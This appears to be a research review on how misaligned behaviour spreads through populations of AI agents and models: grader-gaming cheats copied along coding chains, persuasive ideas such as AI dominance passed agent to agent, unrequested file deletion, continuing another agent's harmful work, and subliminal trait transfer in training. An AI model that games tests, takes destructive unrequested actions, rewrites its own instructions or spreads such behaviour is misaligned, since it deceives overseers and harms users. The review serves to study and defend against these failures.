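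R measures how cheats spread only while they are rare. A chain with R below 1 can still grow if cheats start at a higher share and agents respond strongly to seeing several at once, as in complex contagion. A growing chain can also break by chance, because each agent makes a limited number of attempts. If 2% of attempts produce a cheat and an agent makes 50, it passes on no cheats 36% of the time. Hu and colleagues prove that a chain is very likely to persist if agents make enough attempts and R stays above 1 by some margin as the code changes, provided that cheats don't lose influence on later agents as their share grows.

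They estimated R for two Gemini models, on all problems and on hard problems only, for cheats with and without comments justifying them. Seven of the eight estimates were below 1. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems with justified cheats, where R was 3.4, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 6.3. Only that model's hard-problem chains grew. Its chains began with the bare command, usually without a justification. Later agents embedded the command in normal-looking code and added reasons, and the share of cheats rose sharply between the second and third steps.

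This looks like selection among variants of a behaviour. Versions with a persuasive excuse were more likely to be copied, so they became common. By the sixth step, other models were also more likely to copy the cheat. With ten solutions in view, Qwen3-235B copied the original command 16% of the time and the evolved version 87% of the time. A transmission probability measured on the first cheat can therefore be far too low for later versions.

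The formula also suggests remedies, and the researchers tested one by adding correct solutions to the material each agent read. They calculated that growth should stop when about 53% of the candidate solutions were supplied this way. The chains grew when none were supplied, held steady at 36%, and faded at 53% and 69%. The confirmation is rough, with three runs at each level, but this is one of the few cases in which anyone has predicted a threshold for language-model agents and then tested above and below it.

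A reviewer that filters solutions before agents share them multiplies R by the ratio of its acceptance rate for cheats to its acceptance rate for other passing work. If R is 3.4, the reviewer must accept cheats less than 29% as often as other passing work to bring R below 1. Rejecting honest work raises the ratio, so an overcautious reviewer can partly undo the benefit of rejecting cheats. In tests, most reviewers deciding whether to release finished code let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the weak grader. Acceptance by a faulty test had misled Vaid's coders in much the same way.

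In all the chains in this study, as in most of Vaid's experiments, the researchers supplied the initial cheater. Vaid notes that Muralimohan and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Becomes a Training Signal*, also induced one agent to cheat and then found that the behaviour passed to others.

The way a system assigns work can increase the reach of cheating agents. Hu and colleagues had a coordinating agent choose among four coders using their past submissions and test results. Several coordinators chose the cheating coder more often than they chose an honest version of the same model under the same name. The coordinators never adopted the cheat themselves. But if the team shares its work, a coordinator that favours coders with good test results gives the cheater more tasks, so the other agents see more of its code.

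## Experiments in which agents send one another messages

A cheat in a shared record can spread without any agent trying to pass it on, but a behaviour that travels by message spreads only if an agent that has adopted it mentions it and the recipient accepts it. In early attack studies, software did much of the copying. *Prompt Infection* (2024), which Wu and colleagues describe as a text-based counterpart to Agent Smith, used harmful text that replicated itself as agents communicated. Papadopoulos and colleagues instead studied "mind viruses", their term for ideas that agents had to be persuaded to adopt and then pass on.

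### Ideas in a coding team

Five of the six agents in each team worked on coding tasks for 30 turns, while the sixth promoted an idea. Two kinds of idea were benign (concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems) and two were harmful (the dominance of one country and the dominance of AI over humans). At the end, the agents received a notice that their context was about to disappear and that this was their last chance to write in their memory files. A language model scored each file from 0 to 3, and an agent counted as an adopter only if it clearly advocated the idea in its file.

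Whether an idea spread depended on both the model and the content. The last column of the table covers a second experiment, in which pairs of agents passed on actions that no user had requested, such as deleting files.

| Model | AI welfare, in teams | AI dominance, in teams | Unrequested actions, in chains of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread | Spread | Spread |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Spread | Did not spread | Spread |
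| GPT-5.4 | Spread | Did not spread | Spread about as well as with Haiku |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Spread | Did not spread | Did not spread |

AI dominance also spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B. More capable models tended to resist it, but GPT-5.4 was about as likely as the smaller Haiku to pass on unrequested actions, so capability does not reliably predict resistance.

Adopting a harmful idea rarely led to the most serious conduct. Agents sent a command to the surrounding cloud system in only one of 20 runs with Gemini 3 Flash. More often, they created files meant to make the idea persist. They also discussed pushing out team-mates that had not joined, and agents that had adopted the idea second-hand sometimes started these discussions.

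In fully linked teams, agents often adopted an idea directly from the planted agent. When the planted agent could reach only one team-mate, most ideas failed at the second hop, from that team-mate to the next. But Papadopoulos and colleagues had selected these ideas for how well they spread in fully linked teams, where spread depends more on how persuasive the first agent is than on whether other agents pass the idea on. The failures at the second hop may therefore reflect how they chose the ideas more than how messages spread in general.

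### Chains of up to ten meetings

The second experiment directly tested whether agents that adopted an idea would pass it on. Two agents, each with its own computer, could exchange messages for ten turns. The software then erased their contexts, and any new adopter met another agent that had never seen the idea. Only files carried over between meetings. The agent could edit one of these files, which was added to its instructions at the start of every session. At each step in the chain, the researchers ran a fixed number of meetings, divided them evenly among the latest adopters and recorded what share of the new agents adopted the idea.

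The researchers counted an agent as having adopted an ideology if its files held something it was likely to pass on, even if the idea had changed. They then questioned these agents to see how much of the original view remained. In some chains, the adoption rate held up over ten hops while the original content faded. An argument for AI rights became a custom of treating the next agent as real, and a belief in American dominance became a concern about the computer system the agents ran on. Agents blended each idea with their existing instructions to be helpful and usually retold it in a form they found more acceptable. Ideas that agents copied exactly lasted better.

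A high adoption rate therefore doesn't prove that harmful content is spreading. The drift towards milder ideas was also the opposite of what Hu and colleagues saw in coding chains, where later versions of a cheat became more persuasive. Selection can favour whatever agents will repeat, whether that is a milder idea or a better-justified cheat.

When the researchers moved the ideas from the coding teams into these chains, AI dominance and German dominance failed to spread at the first meeting, and concern for whales lasted only a few hops. The other three ideas reached ten hops, but the agents that adopted them showed little of the original ideology.

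Actions were easier to track because the researchers could check whether an agent had performed them. The four actions ranged from creating a file with an advertisement to deleting a user's files, and all four spread with both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Haiku had rejected every openly harmful ideology, yet it passed on a destructive action that it took to be useful. Another action, which leaked secrets, never spread with Haiku.

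After a small drop at the second hop, the adoption rate for actions stayed nearly constant. The reasons for failed transmission differed between the planted agent and later adopters:

| Adopter | Share of later attempts | Other agent adopted | Adopter failed to pass it on | Other agent did not accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted first agent | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later adopter, idea stored in its instructions | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
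| Later adopter, idea stored in another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The two kinds of later adopter, weighted by how common each was, converted about 50% of the agents they met. They failed to pass the idea on in 28% of meetings, and the other agent rejected it in 21%. A test that measures only whether agents accept a harmful message would miss the failures to pass it on, which were more common than rejections. The last row suggests that stopping agents from editing their own instructions could slow this kind of spread considerably.

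### How many agents each adopter must reach

Papadopoulos and colleagues expect exponential growth when each adopter meets more than 1/p agents before it recovers, where p is the probability that it converts an agent it meets. This threshold is two agents at the average conversion rate of 50%, and about six at the 17% rate for ideas stored in an ordinary file.

The rule assumes that an agent always meets new agents that have not yet adopted the behaviour, which the chain experiment guaranteed. This assumption fails when agents have fixed neighbours, especially in a clustered network. If each agent has six neighbours and one chance to convert each of them, the rule gives a threshold of p = 0.17, but the percolation threshold is 0.20 for a random network and 0.35 for a triangular lattice.

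At p = 0.5, an action would spread through both networks if every agent were susceptible. If half the agents, placed at random, run an immune model such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, an adopter in the random network converts an average of 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.25 others, so the action can still spread. On the lattice it stalls, because 50% immunity is enough to stop even a behaviour that always converts susceptible agents. The 1/p rule would wrongly predict growth there, because it implies that an adopter with six neighbours converts 1.5 others.

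### Warnings, tasks and distrust

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to agents' instructions stopped the actions from spreading. The researchers then searched for messages that could overcome the warning. After 15 rounds and more than 150 attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5, no message had spread beyond one hop.

Warned agents sometimes persuaded the sender to remove the idea from its own instructions. Because this recovery happens through contact with warned agents, it should become faster as more agents have the warning. The models in earlier sections use a constant recovery rate instead.

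The warning worked so well partly because the messages contained open requests to pass something on, which made them easy to recognise. A cheat in a shared record contains no such request. In Vaid's teams, a warning reduced copying of unlabelled cheats but did little once the system had accepted the cheat. Agents that are nearly immune to one kind of spread may therefore still be vulnerable to the other.

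Agents with tasks of their own also transmitted actions less often, mainly because those that adopted an action focused on their work and forgot to pass it on. Agents told that they were talking on a social network were more distrustful. In a simulated social network, other posts also diluted the messages, and the only message that spread even moderately relied partly on conventional malicious software. The researchers also searched posts on Moltbook, a real social network for agents, and found no clear case of successful spread.

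### Taking over unfinished harmful work

Papadopoulos and colleagues' agents could discuss an idea before accepting it. Wu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent instead built a benchmark in which an agent took over harmful work that already appeared to be under way. For comparison, they also gave the agent the same harmful goal as a direct request. The table shows how often each model carried out the harmful action in 20 scenarios.

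| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Unfinished harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, modified to refuse less | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |

The model with the highest figure had weakened refusals and also wrote the unfinished work. The other three models did harm 30 to 45 percentage points more often when they took over that work than when they were asked directly. Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests can therefore underestimate how readily it continues another agent's harmful work.

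Handing over only part of the work usually caused less harm, but not always because the agent corrected course. In 60 such runs, DeepSeek never carried out the harmful action, but it also never completed the safe alternative. It ran out of time in 22 and left the matter unresolved in the other 38. Counting these runs as recovery would greatly overstate how well agents repair one another's mistakes.

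Wu and colleagues use these results in a model with three processes. An agent first originates the behaviour, other agents adopt it, and adopters recover. If each of M decisions has a probability a of starting the behaviour, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one start is

1 − (1 − a)^M.

If a is one in 10,000, there is a 63% chance that the behaviour starts at least once in 10,000 decisions. How far it then spreads depends on d, the average number of agents that receive an adopter's work before it recovers, and q, the chance that each of them adopts the behaviour. The behaviour can grow if dq is above 1. If dq is below 1, each start leads to an average of 1/(1 − dq) adopters, including the first.

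If d = 1.5 and q equals the measured rates, one start leads to an average of 2.5 adopters with GLM-5.3 Flash. With DeepSeek, dq is 1.3, so the behaviour can keep growing. Making agents less likely to start the behaviour would reduce the number of outbreaks but not their size.

The benchmark gives only a rough value for q. The agent received the harmful history as its own context, with an instruction to continue, which is probably more compelling than a message from an unfamiliar agent. Each model attempted each scenario only once per condition, and even zero harm in 20 normal tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The benchmark did not measure d or recovery, and it covers only one hop.

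### Drift during repeated games

Agents can also change without receiving a harmful idea or task. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) describes over 3,500 games in which three agents could each cooperate or exploit the others. Each game lasted five rounds, and the agents exchanged short messages before each decision. In some games all three agents had ordinary instructions to compete, while in others one ordinary player faced a malicious player and a benevolent one. The researchers gave the ordinary player yes-or-no questionnaires before and after.

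The table shows the average change in four antisocial traits, such as manipulativeness and the belief that ends justify means. Positive numbers mean the agent agreed with more antisocial statements after the game than before.

| Model | Three ordinary players | Mixed players | Mixed players, instructions repeated every turn | Mixed players, instructions and trait reminders every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
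| Llama 3.3 70B | +11 points | +35 | +42 | +10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +14 | +23 | +34 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −8 | −7 | +9 | −16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +2 | +3 | +1 |

Llama and DeepSeek became more antisocial even among ordinary players, so competition itself can make several agents antisocial without one influencing another. The additional change in games that included a malicious player is better evidence of that player's influence, and it was large only for Llama and, to a lesser extent, DeepSeek.

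Repeating an agent's instructions often made its behaviour drift more rather than less. Chang and colleagues argue that instructions leave out much of a model's normal character, such as its agreeableness. The instructions also described the agent as a competitive game player, so repeating them may simply have encouraged it to compete. This result does not show whether repeating instructions to be honest or cooperative would also fail.

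Their alternative added reminders of traits the model had shown before the game. This did better than repetition alone in 33 of the researchers' 40 comparisons of the two methods. However, the reminders came from the same collection of statements as the questionnaires, so an agent told to adhere to such statements could agree with more of them afterwards without behaving any better. In three of the four models, the reminded agents won more often than those given only repeated instructions, so the reminders didn't make them less competitive.

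The study also stops at the first affected agent. To show contagion in the sense used here, researchers would need to put that agent in a game with new players and test whether those players changed too.

### False information, bias and harmful content

A planted agent can affect the same team very differently depending on what it sends. *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements of six agents, mostly running GPT-4o-mini, an older small model. One agent defended a wrong answer for ten rounds, and the researchers tracked the accuracy of the other five.

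False information spread most when agents were judging simple facts. Average accuracy across the five networks fell by 17 percentage points between the first and last rounds for facts, 5 for common-sense questions and 3 for mathematics problems. As in El and colleagues' discussions, errors seem to spread less when agents can work out the answer themselves.

Bias hardly spread in any of the networks. When the planted agent defended stereotypes, the others still rejected them almost 100% of the time. In the fully linked team, the planted agent's own rate of right answers rose from 5% to 23%. To test openly harmful content, the researchers surrounded one normal GPT-3.5 agent with five planted ones. The normal agent's messages scored 0.10 for toxicity, while the planted agents' messages averaged 0.92. This test was easy to pass, though, because the researchers had instructed the normal agent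 only to take part in a discussion, not to do the harmful task.

Agents often reject openly harmful content, but they may pass on an error or an action whose harm they don't recognise. Claude Haiku's behaviour shows a similar contrast. Results from experiments with openly harmful messages are therefore weak evidence about how subtler failures spread.

Yu and colleagues conclude that better-connected teams are more vulnerable. In their results for facts, however, the fully linked team lost less accuracy than the ring, the tree or the star. The position of the planted agent seems to matter more. Judging from the network statistics published with the study, this agent sat at the end of the chain, the top of the tree and the hub of the star, and the star's outer agents also formed a ring. The average share of a normal agent's neighbours that was planted can be calculated from that layout.

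| Network | Planted share of neighbours | Accuracy on facts, first round | Accuracy on facts, tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 10% | 93% | 84% |
| Binary tree | 17% | 94% | 75% |
| Ring | 20% | 94% | 78% |
| Fully linked | 20% | 94% | 80% |
| Star with outer ring | 33% | 95% | 67% |

The chain and the star fit this explanation well, while the three networks in between are too similar to rank. Links can also carry corrections, which can protect a dense team while most of its members are right. Once most are wrong, the same links can mislead the others. On mathematics problems, the fully linked team lost the least accuracy with one planted agent, but with five its accuracy was only 44%, compared with 89% with none.

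### Persuasion on larger networks

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) also found that the effect of density depends on who else is speaking. The study used five networks of 18 to 42 agents, copied from follower links between real Twitter users. Agents running one of four GPT and Gemini models read a limited feed of posts for ten rounds. In half of the 4,400 runs, one agent argued for a policy statement, and in the other half a rival argued against it. After every round, the researchers estimated each agent's belief from the probabilities it gave to seven possible answers.

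The densest network had 65% of possible links, compared with 10–26% in the others. A lone persuader moved 22–52% of agents towards its view in the densest network, depending on the model, and 69–83% in the sparser ones. With two rival persuaders, more agents moved towards the first persuader in the densest network (49–68%) than in the sparser ones (37–55%).

A limited feed could explain the first result, because a persuader in a dense network competes with more posts for the same space, but it doesn't explain the reversal. The comparison also rests on a single dense network. The researchers set each agent's starting belief according to how close it was to a persuader, so density may have changed agents' starting beliefs as well as what they read. An agent that already agreed strongly could not become much more convinced.

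Agents that were not told to persuade also passed on some influence, though less than the persuaders did. The study measured this as an association between what agents read and how their beliefs changed, which is weaker evidence of onward transmission than a chain in which the original source is absent. Agents rarely mentioned that their views had shifted, so an operator who monitored only their messages would have missed much of the change.

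### Planted sources and untested clustering

All these experiments except the games between ordinary players planted a source of the behaviour, so they show little about how often it starts on its own. The networks were also small, with at most 42 agents. The chains of pairs covered more hops, but adopters in a chain could not compete for the same neighbours.

None of the experiments varied clustering while keeping every agent's degree the same. In Yu and colleagues' networks, clustering rose from zero in the ring to one in the fully linked team, but so did the number of links. A better test could use the transmission probability already measured in the chains of pairs. To test the contrast calculated above, researchers could place equal numbers of susceptible and immune agents at random on a large triangular lattice and on a random network where each agent also has six neighbours.

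## Experiments in which models train on one another's outputs

A model can also pick up a trait by training on another model's outputs, even if those outputs never mention the trait. Researchers call this subliminal learning. The standard example is the one described earlier, in which a student model picked up a teacher model's preference for cats.

### The basic experiment

Cloud and colleagues introduced this design in 2025, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes its safeguards. The researchers discard any teacher answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format, and the student never sees the instruction that gave the teacher its preference. After training, they ask the student what its favourite animal is, wording the question in many different ways.

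Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. According to *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), the 2026 version of Cloud and colleagues' paper reports that a love of owls passed between models with the same base (the weights from which further training starts) but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

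Ordinary text can carry a trait too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), training on a teacher's paraphrases raised student models' preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18 when it contradicted the preference. A filter that removed praise of dolphins would not have stopped this. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in all eight new tasks tested, but not for every trait. When the task was writing summaries, a love of whales transferred at close to 100% and a love of giraffes did not transfer at all. Students can also pick up a trait related to the teacher's, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), so a test for the teacher's exact trait may miss some of the effect.

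### Why the starting weights matter

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, studied a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A teacher network learns the digits. A student network sees only random noise and learns to match extra outputs of the teacher that have nothing to do with digits. The student still recognises digits better than chance, provided it started from the teacher's initial weights.

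A simplified version of their argument shows why. The same weights produce both the trait and the numbers, so a training step that changes one usually changes the other. Let c be the strength of that link, which can be positive or negative. When the teacher acquires the trait, its numbers shift by an amount proportional to c. When the student learns to copy the shifted numbers, its trait changes by c times that shift. The total change is proportional to

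c × c = c²,

which is never negative. Copying the numbers therefore moves the student towards the trait, whichever way the two happen to be linked. A student with different starting weights has its own link, c′, and the product c × c′ can be positive, negative or zero. Over thousands of examples, these effects probably cancel to a large extent.

The result is exact only for a single small training step. It also doesn't show which features of the text carry the trait, and researchers disagree about that. Feng and colleagues describe one proposal in which making "owl" more likely also makes certain unrelated words or numbers more likely. Another proposal is that the trait is carried by rare places in a text where teachers with different preferences would continue differently. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with synthetic lists that kept only some of their features. In one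 small model, the synthetic lists retained 92% of the transfer in one case and 40% in another, so a teacher's general habits in choosing numbers can carry much of a trait.

### How training choices change the rate

A developer can fine-tune a model by adjusting all its weights or by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses less computing power and trains a small add-on while leaving the original weights unchanged. The add-on's rank limits how many independent directions the change can take. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reported that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when all the weights were adjusted.

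Feng and colleagues dispute this. They trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher that loved cats. A student with all its weights adjusted named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while one with a rank-1 add-on did so 87% of the time. When they tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose, with no peak in the middle. Penalties that kept weight changes small strengthened transfer. So did adding unique lists, but repeating the same lists did not. Transfer required orders of magnitude more data when all the weights were adjusted than it did with a rank-2 add-on. The researchers reported results at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference in a student that still wrote coherently, so these rates are close to a best case for transfer.

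Transmission also depends on how the teacher acquired its trait. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, compared teachers given a trait by instruction with teachers given it by steering, which shifts a model's internal activity in a fixed direction. Instructed teachers passed on animal preferences to a meaningful degree in only one of four small models, while steered teachers did so in all four, even when training updated all the students' weights. The same shift partly reappeared inside the students. A transmission probability measured for one trait and one training method may therefore be a poor guide to other traits or methods.

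### Skills and cheating

Dubiński and colleagues tested more complicated traits, in each case with teachers and students that shared a base model. One teacher had learned to count letters in lists of words with 95% accuracy. After its students trained on its answers to unrelated instructions, their accuracy rose from 27% to 60%. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number lists answered in French to 23.5% of such prompts and to none that contained men's names.

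The result closest to the coding experiments involved a chess game that a model could win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the board. A steered teacher tried to cheat in every game. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% before training. Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers tried in at most 7%, so training on numbers did not in itself cause the cheating. Unlike these students, the agents in Hu and colleagues' coding chains could read the trick they copied.

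However, the chess students learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens (words or parts of words), not just from the numbers it wrote. Someone collecting text from the web wouldn't have these probabilities. In another test, where students had to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a student with the probabilities explained 38% of the variation, while a student with only the text explained none. Letter counting did transfer through text alone, but the chess result doesn't show that published text could spread cheating in the same way.

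### Two model families

Traits spread through training only when a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Hidden traits also spread mainly between models with the same base model. Knowing which models train on which outputs is therefore not enough to predict where a trait will spread.

Suppose models A1, A2 and A3 share one base model, and B1, B2 and B3 share another. A trait starts in A1.

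| Student | Teacher | Trait arrives if every link transmits | Trait arrives if only links within a family transmit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | A1 | Yes | Yes |
| B1 | A1 | Yes | No |
| A3 | B1 | Yes | No |
| B2 | B1 | Yes | No |
| B3 | B2 | Yes | No |

A3 has the same base as A1 but does not acquire the trait, because its only connection to A1 runs through B1. If A3 trained on A2's outputs instead, it could acquire the trait. If the trait had started in B1, it would have reached B2 and B3 through the same links, but not the models in family A.

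Weak transfer between families would let a trait occasionally cross these barriers. If each link transmits the trait with probability 0.8 within a family and 0.05 between families, the trait reaches A3 from A1 once in 400 attempts and B3 about once in 31. Brand names don't reliably show which models belong to the same family, since models sold under one name can have different bases.

Whether a different base model prevents transfer also depends on what the data contains. Feng and colleagues discuss experiments in which a preference passed between different base models through answers to ordinary instructions, even after filtering. Judges could often find subtle traces of the preference in that text, and any model can learn from traces it can read. A developer who trains on openly bad examples, such as cheating code, has no reason to expect that using a different base model will prevent transfer.

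Links between finished models can't form loops either, because a model can train only on outputs that already exist. The spectral threshold therefore predicts poorly how far a trait can spread, as in Xie and colleagues' one-way line of agents.

### Repeated generations

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracked traits through chains of models, each trained on the previous model's outputs. Traits that reached the first student model decayed slowly but were still present in later generations. This result excludes chains in which the trait failed to reach the first student, so it describes how long traits persist once established, not how often they become established.

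The same paper discusses a similar experiment by other researchers, who restarted from the original base model in every round and let the text express the trait openly. The seven traits tested usually declined or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse, which might lead a developer to reject the model.

A trait that weakens slowly can last a long time. If it keeps 90% of its strength per generation, about 35% is left after ten generations, compared with about 3% if it keeps 70%. If developers replaced their models every six months, ten generations would take five years. One teacher can also have many students, so the number of affected models can grow while the trait weakens in each.

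### The share and number of contaminated examples

Most training sets mix data from several sources. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) took 10,000 examples from a teacher model that favoured a particular animal and replaced some of them with numbers that carried no bias. The student model's preference for that animal rose as the share of biased examples increased.

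*Subliminal Corruption* (Vir and Bhatnagar, 2025) reports a sudden jump in how often a student model agreed with users' false statements as it trained on more of a teacher model's outputs. The teacher was a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, that habitually agreed with such statements. The student, which started out correcting users, trained on between 100 and 8,000 of the teacher's number lists. At about 250 lists, it agreed with false statements about 94% of the time, and more lists changed little. Vir and Bhatnagar call this a phase transition, but 100 lists was the only smaller amount they tested, so the rise could be fairly gradual between 100 and 250. They also scored the responses with an automatic measure of text similarity, which may confuse agreement with similar wording.

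In the experiment with 250 lists, all of the student's new training data came from the bad teacher. In the mixed 10,000-example sets, the number and share of contaminated examples rose together. These experiments therefore don't show whether the number or the share matters. If the share matters, a developer can protect a student by adding clean data, but if the number matters, a large training set could be risky even when only 1% of it is contaminated. Researchers could test this by keeping the number of contaminated examples fixed while varying the amount of clean data.

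Whether a student acquires a trait from a certain share of contaminated data or a fixed number of contaminated examples would also affect how the trait spreads through a network. Suppose a student trains equally on the outputs of three teachers and acquires a trait only if at least half its data is contaminated. It then needs two affected teachers, which makes the trait a complex contagion. Clustering could help such a trait spread, since two teachers that learned from the same affected model are both likely to have it. If a fixed number of examples is enough, one affected teacher could suffice. None of the training studies discussed here varied clustering in a network of models.

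### Hidden influence without training

A related effect can occur through messages, without any change to the weights. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave the first of six Qwen2.5-7B agents a hidden cue that favoured an animal without naming it. The agents then passed messages down a line, and the researchers removed the few runs in which a message named the animal. Messages about arbitrary numbers can also shift an agent's answers, so the fairest baseline is a conversation about random numbers. The table shows how many times as often each agent named the lion after a conversation about an average cue as after one about random numbers.

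| Position in the line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate relative to random numbers | 20.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Of the ten animals, six showed a statistically clear effect at the fourth agent and three at the sixth. Sending replies back up the line made no significant difference. Effects on truthfulness were much smaller. In lines of three agents, cues chosen to raise or lower the first agent's accuracy on questions about common misconceptions produced an average accuracy gap of 1.0 percentage point in that agent and 0.4 points in the third. The researchers had picked the strongest cues they could find, so accidental influence of this kind is probably weaker.

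They expect each cue to work only on particular models, although an agent running another model might still repeat the cue. That agent could pass on a bias it doesn't have, whereas B1 in the family example doesn't acquire the trait and so doesn't pass it on. They did not test lines of agents running different models.

### Retraining on what society believes

*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) studies a wider loop in which AI systems influence people and then retrain on what people say. The paper is purely theoretical and tracks distortion, meaning how far beliefs or AI outputs are from the truth.

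The model starts with a separate equation for each person. Repeated communication evens out the differences between people, and the AI learns only from their average, so two quantities describe the long run. If E is the average distortion in society and Q is the distortion in the AI's output, then

next E = mE + bQ

next Q = γQ + (1 − γ)E,

where γ is the weight of the AI's earlier state in retraining. The other two coefficients are

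m = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α and b = (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ).

Here δ is the share of distortion that people remove by checking or forgetting, μ is the share of their information that comes from AI, α is how strongly social sharing amplifies distortion, and κ is the share of the AI's distortion that a regulator filters out. Distortion dies away if

m + b < 1.

The retraining weight γ affects how fast distortion grows or fades, but it does not appear in this condition.

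Bos and Bosi conclude that the feedback loop can make small errors grow, and that society needs more filtering as it relies more on AI. Their condition doesn't support the second conclusion. The sum m + b is a weighted average of α(1 − δ), the growth factor for social sharing, and (1 − δ)(1 − κ), the factor for AI. The AI factor is always below 1, because retraining averages society's distortion without amplifying it. Distortion can therefore grow only if α(1 − δ) is above 1, and in that case it would grow without AI too. With δ = 0.2 and α = 1.5, more AI makes the system easier to stabilise:

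| Information from AI | m | b without filtering | Filtering needed to stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 | 0.08 | Even perfect filtering is not enough |
| 25% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.48 | None |

A model in which AI systems magnified errors in their training data could lead to the opposite conclusion.

The pattern of links does not affect the long-run condition either. Bos and Bosi examine homophily, the tendency of people to listen mostly to others like themselves. This differs from clustering, since a network can have many triangles without dividing into separate communities. Homophily makes local distortions last longer. In their equations, each round multiplies the differences between groups by m times the second-largest eigenvalue of the network of attention. With m = 0.9, an eigenvalue of 0.5 leaves 2% of the initial difference after five rounds, and an eigenvalue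 of 0.95 leaves 46%. A regulator that wants to limit total distortion over a fixed period may therefore need stronger filtering in a divided society, even if the distortion eventually disappears.

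## Harmful behaviour in deployed agent populations

Outside experiments, agents that behave alike may have influenced one another, may have come together because they were already alike, or may share a model or a task. Knowing who is linked to whom isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, as Shalizi and Thomas showed for people, so researchers need other data.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
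|---|---|---|
| Agents influence one another | An agent changes after reading an adopter's output and would not have changed otherwise | Logs of what each agent read, or reruns with one message removed |
| Similar agents link up | Linked agents behaved alike before they met | Each agent's behaviour before and after the link formed |
| Agents share a model, training or a task | Agents that never met behave alike too | Isolated agents with the same model and task |

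An operator can save an agent's session just before the agent reads a message, then continue it many times with and without that message, which is impossible with people. These reruns require the original model and complete logs.

### Toxic replies on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai, launched in 2023, is a social network whose accounts are all AI agents. People write a description of an agent's personality, and the agent then posts and comments on its own. *Harm in AI-Driven Societies* (Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara, 2026) analysed about 8 million English posts and comments from the site. Older models generated most of the site's text, and one of them, GPT-3.5-Turbo, generated about a third.

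The platform does not document which posts it shows to which agents. The researchers tried to infer this from who followed whom and who commented on the same posts, but their guesses did not match the agents' likes and comments. They therefore counted an agent as exposed to a post only if the agent commented on it. They scored every text with an automatic classifier and labelled the highest-scoring tenth as toxic.

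Most toxic comments replied to toxic posts, although many replied to harmless ones. Agents that had commented on more posts were more likely to have written at least a set number of toxic comments, and this likelihood rose faster with toxic posts than with harmless ones. Very toxic posts had no clearly greater effect than moderately toxic ones. A simple classifier that used only the number of toxic posts each agent had commented on could identify with 87% accuracy which agents had written toxic comments.

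Much of the link between exposure and toxic commenting would appear even if exposure had no influence on agents. Every exposure is also a comment by the agent, so agents with more exposures have had more chances to write something toxic. If each comment has a 5% chance of being toxic, whatever the agent reads, the chance that it has written at least one toxic comment is 40% after 10 comments and 92% after 50.

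The gap between toxic and harmless posts could arise in the same way. If a tenth of posts are toxic, an agent that has commented on 20 toxic posts has probably made about 200 comments, while one that has commented on 20 harmless posts has made about 22. If every comment has a 5% chance of being toxic, the first agent is almost certain to have written a toxic comment, and the second has a 68% chance. The number of toxic posts an agent has commented on may therefore predict toxicity largely because it measures how active the agent is.

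The agents' personalities might explain why toxic comments cluster under toxic posts, though their activity does not. An agent given a hostile personality may choose hostile posts and reply in kind. The paper's evidence on this is contradictory. It reports that, among agents that wrote toxic comments without having commented on a toxic post, only 0.68% had no explicit instruction to be toxic. That would make instructions the main cause, but the paper concludes that they do not account for most of the toxicity. The 0.68% may be a misprint for 68%.

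Coppolillo and colleagues also report a trade-off between agents that react to toxic posts and agents that are toxic unprompted, with a correlation of −0.81 between their two measures. Part of this correlation results from how the measures are defined. The first is the share of an agent's replies to toxic posts that are toxic, and the second is the share of its toxic replies that went to harmless posts. Suppose an agent has replied to 10 toxic posts and written 5 toxic replies to harmless ones. If one of its 10 replies to toxic posts was toxic, it scores 10% on the first measure and 83% on the second. If five were toxic, it scores 50% on both, even though its behaviour towards harmless posts is the same in both cases.

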